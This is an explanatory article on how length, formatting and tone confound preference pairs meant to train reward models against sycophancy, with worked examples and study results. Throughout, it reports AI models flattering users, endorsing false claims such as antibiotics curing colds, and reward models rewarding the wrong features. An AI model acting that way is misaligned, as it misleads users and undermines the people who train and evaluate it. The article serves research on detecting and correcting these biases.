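# Length, formatting and tone as confounds in preference pairs meant to isolate approval-seeking

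## What is a preference pair, and how can length, layout or tone spoil one?

A preference pair is one prompt with two answers, one marked as better (the chosen answer) and the other as worse (the rejected answer). Developers of AI assistants use these pairs to shape a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text, because most people can tell which of two answers is better even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Many pairs come from paid labellers or ordinary users who pick between two answers. Developers also make pairs for specific purposes. To teach a model to follow an instruction, for instance, they can generate one answer with the instruction in the prompt and one without it, and mark the first as chosen. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that "chosen" is a relative term, so both answers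 may be wrong as long as the chosen one is less wrong.

A developer who wants a model to stop flattering its users can make pairs in the same way, with one flattering and one honest answer to each prompt. But the two answers will rarely differ only in flattery.

### From pairs to scores

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give an answer a numerical score. The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

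P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change these probabilities, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?*. Anything the two answers share therefore cancels out, which leaves every difference between them as a possible explanation of the choice, whether or not the developer had it in mind.

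Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. In best-of-n selection, they have the language model produce n answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Both methods favour high-scoring answers, even when the score is high for a bad reason.

Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Training raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The method keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with how much more probable the answer has become than it was under a reference copy of the model.

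A language model can also judge answers by following a written instruction instead of using a trained score. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4 choose the better of two answers to a question or grade a single answer. Its verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. The paper calls a judge's preference for long answers that are no better than short ones "verbosity bias". According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), that bias now differs between model families, so a correction developed for one company's judge may not suit another's.

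### Approval-seeking, and what studies measure in its place

Approval-seeking means shaping an answer to please the user where that departs from what is true or useful to them. Readers can't observe that aim in the text, so most studies measure sycophancy as a countable pattern of behaviour. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, but it measures behaviour, such as whether feedback on a poem grows more positive once the user claims to have written it, or whether a model drops a correct answer when the user asks if it is sure. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, treats sycophancy as a pattern in outputs because most studies have no way to observe intent.

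Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that the word "sycophancy" implies a wish for approval, while none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. They would rather call what those studies measure "agreeableness bias". Two models with the same sycophancy score may also have different faults, one seeking approval and the other avoiding conflict, and *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that the same fix may not work for both. Still, it is hard to build preference pairs without substituting behaviour for motive, since labels can only be attached to text.

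Discussions of sycophancy need to distinguish agreement from tone. Agreement means endorsing the user's claim, plan or view of themselves, whether or not the endorsement is deserved. Tone means the warmth, praise, hedging and acknowledgement with which the answer addresses the user. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) writes c for the user's claim, y for the model's answer and y* for the truth. Agreement is sycophantic when y = c but y* ≠ c, and genuine when all three are the same. Praise such as "You are fantastic" is separate from both and can accompany either. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, a bare "yes, 5" is sycophantic agreement without praise, while a compliment followed by the correct answer is praise without agreement.

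The notation also shows why agreement is not a fault in itself. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, so its grader must first decide whether the user's claim is valid. If the honest answer disagreed with the user in every pair, the model would learn to be contrary.

Confusing agreement with tone can lead to conflicting sycophancy rankings. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to a user's factual objections, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic of the models it covers, while ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and indirectness in personal advice, ranks it as the least. Experimenters can try to vary agreement while holding tone constant. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers gave their assistants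 identical instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style and varied only how each assistant treated the user's views. Identical instructions do not guarantee identical tone in the answers, and how far warmth can be separated from deference is disputed.

### One pair, many differences

Suppose a user writes: "I've come down with a cold, so I'm starting antibiotics. They'll surely clear it up."

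The approval-seeking answer begins, "Great thinking, and well done for acting so quickly! You're absolutely right that antibiotics will clear up your cold. To get the most out of them:" and then gives three bullet points, "take every dose on time", "finish the whole course" and "rest and drink plenty of water".

The honest answer reads: "Antibiotics will not clear up your cold, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act only on bacteria. Rest and drink plenty of water."

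A developer marks the honest answer as chosen. The intended lesson is in the first row of this table.

| Property | Approval-seeking answer | Honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the user's claim | endorses it | rejects it |
| Truth of the main statement | false | true |
| Effect on the user's plan | encourages it | discourages it |
| Praise | two compliments | none |
| Warmth | eager, with an exclamation mark | neutral |
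| Emphasis | "absolutely" | none |
| Opening words | a compliment | the correction |
| Length | 41 words | 23 words |
| Layout | a lead-in and three bullet points | two plain sentences |
| Reasons given | none | one |
| Practical advice | four things to do | two things to do |
| Negation | none | "not" |
| Technical vocabulary | none | "viruses", "bacteria" |

The second and third rows follow from the first and do little harm. Most of the others could change without changing the verdict. Even the opening words matter, since Lambert lists a bias towards the start of an answer, which has an outsized effect on the choice, among the known hazards of preference data.

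The feature in each of these rows is a confound if it varies with the intended difference across the whole set of pairs, because the data then can't show which of the two drove the choice. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trace such misleading associations to causes like a shared origin. Here the shared origin would be the developer's instruction. If a developer asks a model for an enthusiastic reply that will please the user, the reply is likely to combine agreement, compliments and bullet points.

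As a remedy, they had people revise each text so that its correct label flipped, without making unnecessary changes. Classifiers trained on the original texts failed on the revised ones, which suggests they had relied heavily on incidental features. Applied to preference data, the same idea gives a near-miss pair: two answers that differ only in the property the pair is meant to teach. A near miss for the honest answer above would be: "Antibiotics will clear up your cold, because bacteria cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Rest and drink plenty of water." It is two words shorter, and its layout and tone are the same. However, a model could still learn from this pair to avoid medical errors in general, and learn nothing about pleasing users.

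Pairs that differ in only one feature are hard to write. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to build pairs that differ mainly in one of five features, including sycophancy. In their sample pair for sycophancy, the plain answer has nine words and the sycophantic one has 24. Both answers also correctly describe exercise as healthy, so the pair varies praise but not agreement with a false claim.

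### A rule that ignores the user's claim

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs like the antibiotics pair, each built around a different false belief. In every pair, the honest answer is the chosen one and the two answers differ in length. The approval-seeking answer is longer in 800 pairs, so the rule "prefer the shorter answer" picks correctly in those 800 using only a word count. The table compares this rule with one that checks the user's claim, on these pairs and on two other sets of the same size.

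| Set of 1,000 pairs | Approval-seeking answer is longer in | "Prefer the shorter answer" | "Reject the answer that endorses a false claim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 800 | 80% | 100% |
| Length-balanced | 500 | 50% | 100% |
| Length relation reversed | 200 | 20% | 100% |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that could detect only length would best fit the original pairs by scoring the shorter answer about 1.39 points higher, because σ(1.39) is 0.8. It would do the same on the reversed set and be wrong four times in five, with the same confidence as before. A developer who tested it only on more pairs built like the originals would see 80% accuracy. Such a reversal is plausible. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one collection of advice requests, the answers endorsing the user were the shorter ones.

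The same pairs can mislead a tester in the opposite direction. A judge that always picks the longer answer would choose the approval-seeking one 800 times, and the tester might well report severe sycophancy.

One could reply that 80% is not 100%, and that the 200 exceptions give training a reason to look past length. That is right as far as it goes. A feature that comes apart from the intended one in a fifth of the pairs is less dangerous than a feature that never does. Suppose, then, that all 1,000 approval-seeking answers open with a compliment and none of the honest ones do. Let the reward model subtract *a* points for endorsing a false claim and *b* points for opening with a compliment. In every pair the honest answer leads by *a* + *b*, and the data fix only that sum. Three very different reward functions fit equally well:

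| Penalty for false agreement (*a*) | Penalty for a compliment (*b*) | Probability of the honest answer, on the original pairs | Probability of the honest answer, when it has the compliment and the false answer has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% |

The last column comes from the difference *a* − *b*. A language model trained against the function in the bottom row would learn to be curt, and could still tell people that antibiotics cure colds. Another 10,000 pairs built the same way would leave the three functions exactly tied. A different kind of pair, in which the honest answer contains the compliment, would separate them.

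*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states the well-established general result that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that induce the same preferences. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. The ambiguity in the compliment example is worse, because the competing functions lead to different behaviour as soon as an answer departs from the original recipe.

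Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed that a reward model can predict held-out preferences accurately and still reward the wrong behaviour. They used simulated robots whose true reward they knew, and trained reward models on 52,326 preferences for each of three tasks. The models reached between 93% and 98% accuracy on held-out comparisons. In the feeding task, the robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the training examples approached from the front, so "closer to the mouth" and "further towards the back of the head" ranked them in much the same order. The reward model learned to favour movement towards the back of the head, and the robot trained on it pushed the spoon towards and even behind the head. That robot succeeded in 60% of attempts, against 99% for one trained on the true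 reward. In the itch-scratching task, the figures were 1% and 97%.

Language reward models show a milder version of the problem seen with robot arms. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, changing only the random seeds. On familiar data for summarisation and helpful dialogue, the models' accuracies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 fresh answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Near-ties among the 16 may explain part of that, but they do not explain why reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the winning answers markedly lower than the model that had picked them.

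## How strongly do raters and reward models favour long and structured answers?

Length was the first surface feature researchers studied closely in language reward models, because assistants kept writing longer answers after reinforcement learning. Earlier papers mostly dismissed this as a quirk of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the apparent improvement came from length alone.

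### Rewarding nothing but length

Llama-7B, a small open language model, was trained in three settings. In WebGPT, people chose between two long answers to a question. In Stack, the better answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, the worse one under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs", and no human rated them.

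After training, answers in all three settings were longer and scored higher. To separate the two changes, the researchers grouped answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared average scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the overall score rose by 0.82, but the rise within bands was only 0.02, about 2% of the overall rise.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
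|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward-model score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean length before / after training, in tokens | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of the score gain within length bands | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Wins over the starting model: learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins over the starting model: length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
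| Wins over the starting model: longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% is rough because the trained model's WebGPT answers were so long that few fell in the same length band as the earlier ones. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Stack's figure is high at least partly because its answers were already near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

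The length-only row comes from a blunter experiment. Singhal and colleagues discarded the reward model and used the formula

R(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|,

where len(y) is the length of the answer and L is a target: 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly L tokens earns 1, and an answer half as long earns 0.5. Models trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as models trained on the learned reward.

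Language models judged these contests in place of people, and the researchers warn that such judges may favour length, but that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT and RLCD, choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer answers than the length-trained model gave, yet they won less often. Training towards a target length must therefore have changed the content too. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented the length-trained model from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to add description instead. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

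In the first version of the paper, Singhal and colleagues also compared models trained on the learned reward directly with those trained on length. The length-trained models won 48% of the time on WebGPT, 43% on Stack and 48% on RLCD, so the learned reward helped, but only by small margins for a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons.

The preference for length in the data was mild. Always picking the longer answer would have been right in only 56% to 63% of pairs, yet the reward models' scores tracked length closely. A weak pattern can dominate a reward model if it is the easiest one to learn. Throughout training, the models' confidence stayed low on most pairs. The pairs on which it rose mostly fitted the rule "longer is better", and most of the confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred.

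Balancing the data by length did not reliably stop reward models from favouring longer answers. The researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT the correlation with length disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack the correlation almost disappeared, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above guessing. On RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

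Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found the same imbalance in a later model. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, they trained reward models on dialogue data from Anthropic, in which the chosen answer was the longer one in 58% of pairs. Their standard model was right 80% of the time when the chosen answer was longer and 59% of the time when it was shorter. Its overall accuracy of 71% does not show this gap. Scores rose steadily with length among short answers, more slowly among medium ones, and erratically among long ones, so deducting a fixed amount per word would be wrong for most lengths.

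### Changing one feature at a time

Correlations in ordinary data can't show whether people dislike short answers because they are short or because they contain less. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to keep the content constant while changing one feature at a time: length, structure (lists and other formatting), jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. They used 100 queries for each feature. The length, structure and jargon queries came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Its operators also estimate how much style affects the votes. The sycophancy queries each expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness queries were about research on language processing.

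GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrote an ordinary answer to strengthen the feature being tested, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any general polish from rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were crowd workers for four features and the researchers themselves for vagueness, which took specialist knowledge. Four reward models, all trained on an open collection of preference data called Skywork, then scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models judged them.

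Two measures summarise the results. For pair i, let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the answer with the strengthened feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ and miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|.

Skew is how often the model picks the answer with a given feature, such as jargon, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A model can match people on skew and still be miscalibrated. If the model picks the jargon-heavy answer in only the first 50 of 100 pairs, and people pick the jargon-heavy answer in only the other 50, both have a skew of 50% but they disagree on every pair.

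Averaged over the five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The features differed a great deal:

- **Length.** The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, and people in 33.7%.
- **Structure.** The reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, but so did people, at about the same rate. The two disagreed in only about 13% of pairs.
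- **Jargon.** The reward models preferred it in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%. They disagreed more than half the time.

The 89.5% is the most striking number but the least worrying if human taste is the standard. Jargon is worse than it looks, because the reward models disagreed with people at least as often as they would have if both had chosen independently at those two rates, which is in about 49% of pairs. Models and people also disagreed in more than half of the pairs for vagueness.

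The researchers also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. The correlation averaged over the five features was +0.36 for reward-model choices and −0.12 for human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices, but the signs matter more than the ratio, because on average the models favoured these features and people slightly disfavoured them. Structure was an exception, since people clearly favoured it.

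Part of the explanation may lie in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Skew measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much, so the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% does not establish amplification, although the researchers suggest that reward models exaggerate small imbalances. If a reward model adds 0.1 points for a list, the predicted chance that the answer with the list is chosen rises from 50% to 52.5% under the Bradley–Terry formula. Yet on pairs that differ in nothing else, that answer scores higher every time. A high skew therefore shows a consistent preference, which may be strong or weak.

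The human judgments are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among the three raters by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Length pairs scored 71.9% and sycophancy pairs 74.1%, while random votes between the two answers would average 75%. Raters could also vote for a tie, which lowers the chance level somewhat, but some of the models' disagreement with the human majority must reflect disagreement among the raters themselves. With around 90 usable pairs per feature, the 33.7% for length has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so people's preference against the longer answers is probably real.

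The rewriting may also not have isolated each feature cleanly. In the sample pair for length, the longer answer adds jargon as well ("muscular fortification"). Where the appendix should print the instruction for removing structure, it repeats the one for removing agreeable language. This may be an editing error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, those pairs did not isolate structure.

On sycophancy, people chose the agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Despite these similar overall rates, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in 40.6% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The commercial judges preferred the agreeable answer in roughly 75% to 85% of cases. A developer who uses such a judge to label preference pairs could introduce a preference for flattery that the crowd workers didn't have.

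How much this reveals about approval-seeking is less clear. GPT-4o was told to make the answer more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. As in the exercise pair, the result can be praise without any false claim. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same definition when they later retrained the reward models to reject these features.

### Lists, bold type and a few hundred pairs

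Layout is easier to isolate than length, because one can remove bold type without changing any words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested six patterns: bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are...". For each pattern, they collected 200 answers that contained it and made a copy of each with the pattern removed. A judge indifferent to the pattern should prefer each version about half the time. The table shows how often four of the models they tested preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half.

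| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% | 85% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |

These models are from 2024, so the exact numbers are dated, but the variation in their preferences across formats is more informative. FsfairX almost always chose the bold version and almost always chose the version without emojis. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, was neutral on lists but chose bold 98% of the time. OffsetBias, which other researchers derived from FsfairX to remove several known biases, chose lists 84% of the time, more often than FsfairX did, which suggests that correcting one surface preference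 does not guarantee against another.

Formatting can also reverse a judge's preference. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers reached 148.51 metres. GPT-4 preferred the second, whose notation was more rigorous. After the researchers put parts of the first answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred the first.

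Zhang and colleagues then tested how much data it takes to create such a preference. They removed every example containing the pattern from a dataset of AI-labelled comparisons, then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the pattern and the rejected one was the same answer without it.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
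|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs at most. Even a few hundred handmade pairs against flattery could therefore affect a reward model when added to a large general dataset. If the honest answers in those pairs are all plain prose and the flattering ones all have bullet points, the model could learn to score bullet points lower everywhere.

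The experiment makes the effect look easier to produce than it usually would be. The rest of the data no longer contained the pattern, so there were no examples of a rejected list to offset the added pairs. Layout was also the only difference between the two answers in those pairs, whereas in a pair about flattery, the compliments and the false claim would also account for part of the preference. A real dataset with lists among both the preferred and the rejected answers would probably weaken the effect, though this isn't guaranteed.

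A small preference also has a larger effect once a language model trains against it, because adding bold type is much easier than improving an argument. Zhang and colleagues trained language models with a reward model biased towards both bold and lists. With direct preference optimisation, training on one fixed batch of 60,000 pairs produced about as much of this formatting as training on 20,000. Further rounds, each with newly written and scored answers, increased it.

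### When the longer answer deserves to win

A preference for longer answers can be reasonable. One could lengthen the honest answer about antibiotics and colds by stating the point twice, or by adding that needless antibiotics can have side effects and help bacteria become resistant. Both additions raise the word count, but a sensible reader would prefer the second. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged in the first version of their paper that raters may legitimately prefer longer and more informative answers, and that the success of the length-only reward does not prove that the raters' judgements were flawed.

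Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested this experimentally in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They treat an answer's quality as the sum of desirability, which covers traits such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer. They estimate information mass by conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is, given the question). GPT-4 wrote answers under different instructions and judged them against its ordinary answers.

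In GPT-4's judgments, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones, but length alone did not determine the results. An answer repeated three times lost to a single copy of it. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost, with about the same information mass as the ordinary answers.

That is decent evidence about GPT-4 but weaker evidence about human readers. Entropy also rises with unnecessary detail, and a judge can ignore pasted repetition but still overvalue thoroughness. In one of the paper's examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 voted for an answer with hundreds of words of reasoning, while the human voter chose the concise one.

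Evidence from people agrees with the experiments with GPT-4, except that it doesn't show people overvaluing length. In nearly 50,000 Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues analysed, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Yet when Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, people preferred the longer version only a third of the time. The comparison is loose because the prompts and raters differed, but both results make sense if people want what usually comes with length rather than length itself.

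Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the true quality of an answer no longer depends on it once the prompt and all the other measured features are fixed. By that test, length is spurious in a comparison that already accounts for how much explanation each answer gives, but if nobody has measured explanation, length stands in for it and counts as relevant. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether length is a bias simply because they measured different features alongside it. Lists can also be relevant, since numbered steps help someone assembling a shelf, and a reward model is right to favour them there.

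In preference pairs about approval-seeking, a preference for length is a confound even when it is legitimate. If the honest answers are longer because they explain why the user is wrong, raters may reasonably choose them for the explanation, and the reward model may learn only to favour explanations.

Whether the preference for length is legitimate matters more when deciding what to do about it, because a correction can remove useful signal. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that earlier corrections made reward models less accurate by neglecting the legitimate influence of length, and they propose an adaptive correction instead. Zhao and colleagues' corrected model was almost equally accurate whether the chosen answer was longer (71%) or shorter (67%), but its overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. That drop may be acceptable, since a model biased towards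 length scores higher on a test set in which longer answers usually win.

Correcting a reward model's preference for length can also overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (both under 200 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. A reward model unaffected by padding would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often with or without it. An older reward model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse with padding and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

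Even so, the newer models do not penalise length in general. On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark for reward models, Fein and colleagues found a correlation between length and score of 0.611 for the older model and 0.267 for one of the newer ones. The same reward model can penalise padding in mathematics and still give higher scores to longer answers elsewhere, so a single "length bias" figure is of limited use.

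*BiasReducer* (2026), which presents a method for correcting such biases, also builds a test set from 140,000 Arena comparisons. It selects pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. These pairs expose a reward model that always favours length. But a model that always picked the shorter answer would get every pair right, so a good score needs checking against pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

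## Do raters reward agreement itself, and are agreeing answers longer or shorter?

A common and plausible explanation of sycophancy is that raters choose agreeable answers because people like to be agreed with, and reward models then learn to score agreement highly. But a rater who picks the agreeing answer may instead be responding to its warmth or length, or may think the user was right.

### The evidence from 2023

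Sharma and colleagues tried to separate these reasons in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's data on helpful dialogue and had a language model compare the two answers in each pair on 23 traits, including which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each trait shifts an answer's odds of being chosen when the other traits are equal. Matching the user's beliefs was among the most predictive traits, although its rank depended on the set-up. Truthfulness also raised an answer's odds of being chosen.

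Several of the 23 traits described form or tone, including structure, concision, friendliness, empathy and an authoritative manner, so a preference for friendly answers can't explain the result. Length is harder to rule out, because including concision in the regression does not hold the word count fixed. A language model may well rate a tight 300-word answer as more concise than a rambling 100-word one.

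In another test, Sharma and colleagues had one of Anthropic's reward models compare convincingly written answers that endorsed a misconception with answers that corrected it. The model scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the model usually scored the correction higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. This suggests that the 95% partly reflects a preference for fuller answers.

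### Three datasets, sorted by whether the user was right

If most users in a dataset are right, raters who want correct answers will also choose ones that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore graded the users' claims as well as the answers. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and graded the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue data, crowd workers picked the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. The second dataset contained votes from Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, a dataset made to study diverse values, people in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs.

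A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rated each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). The gap is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
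| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and ties were the most common outcome. Among pairs that did not tie, though, the preference was 59%, about as strong as the 58% preference for length in Zhao and colleagues' Anthropic pairs, which was enough to bias their reward model. However, when Bharadwaj and colleagues had answers rewritten to be more agreeable, people chose the rewritten versions only about half the time.

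The gaps look different once the claims are sorted by validity:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. That seems fair for HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, because the gap is larger where the user was right. Chatbot Arena is a problem for this conclusion because its largest gap in the table is for moral claims that the grader judged invalid, where agreement is least deserved.

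The size of that difference is uncertain. The researchers reported any slice with more than 100 comparisons, and with so few, the margin of error would be over ten points either way. The +23.4% would still be clearly positive, but the −2.3% could easily be zero. The effect of stakes also differs between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones (16.3% versus 7.8%), but in HH-RLHF it was smaller (2.9% versus 12.5%).

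One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, and so may be defending their own claims. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is likely to share the prompt's misconception. Comparing the three datasets can't test this, because they also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

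Even a gap confined to valid claims could do harm, because a reward model doesn't receive the validity labels. If most users in the data are right, it may learn that agreement is good in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge.

The gaps are also raw differences, not adjusted for length, which could bias them in either direction. Suppose raters cared only about length and chose the longer answer 58% of the time. If the more agreeable answer were longer in 70% of pairs, raters would choose it about 53% of the time (0.7 × 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.42). Length would then account for three of the nine points between an even split and the observed 59%. If the more agreeable answer were longer in 30% of pairs, raters would choose it 47% of the time on length alone, and the 59% would understate their preference for agreement.

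### How often reward models score agreement above correction

Shapira and colleagues tested reward models directly, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to the assistant's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had language models write 128 answers, half with instructions to support the user's stance and half with instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

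The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer. The models favoured correction on most prompts, but this doesn't protect users on the rest, because training and selection act on each prompt separately. When the researchers used best-of-n selection, a larger n made sycophantic answers more common on prompts where agreement scored higher and rarer on the others.

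Their mathematics explains why. For one prompt, let p be the share of answers that agree with the user before training, and let Δ be the average score of the agreeing answers minus the average score of the correcting ones. Let β be the strength of the training pressure. When β is small,

change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ β · p(1 − p) · Δ.

If the model already corrects the user almost every time, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so there is little to amplify. Otherwise, the direction depends on the sign of Δ.

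The formula also shows how a preference for length can produce sycophancy. Suppose a reward model gives *a* points for agreement and *b* points per word. Then

Δ = a + b · (average length of agreeing answers − average length of correcting answers).

A reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes agreement (*a* = 0) can still change how often answers agree if it rewards length. If it adds half a point per 100 words and agreeing answers are 40 words longer, Δ is 0.2. With β at 1 and 30% of answers agreeing before training, that share rises by about four percentage points. If agreeing answers were 40 words shorter, the share would fall by about as much.

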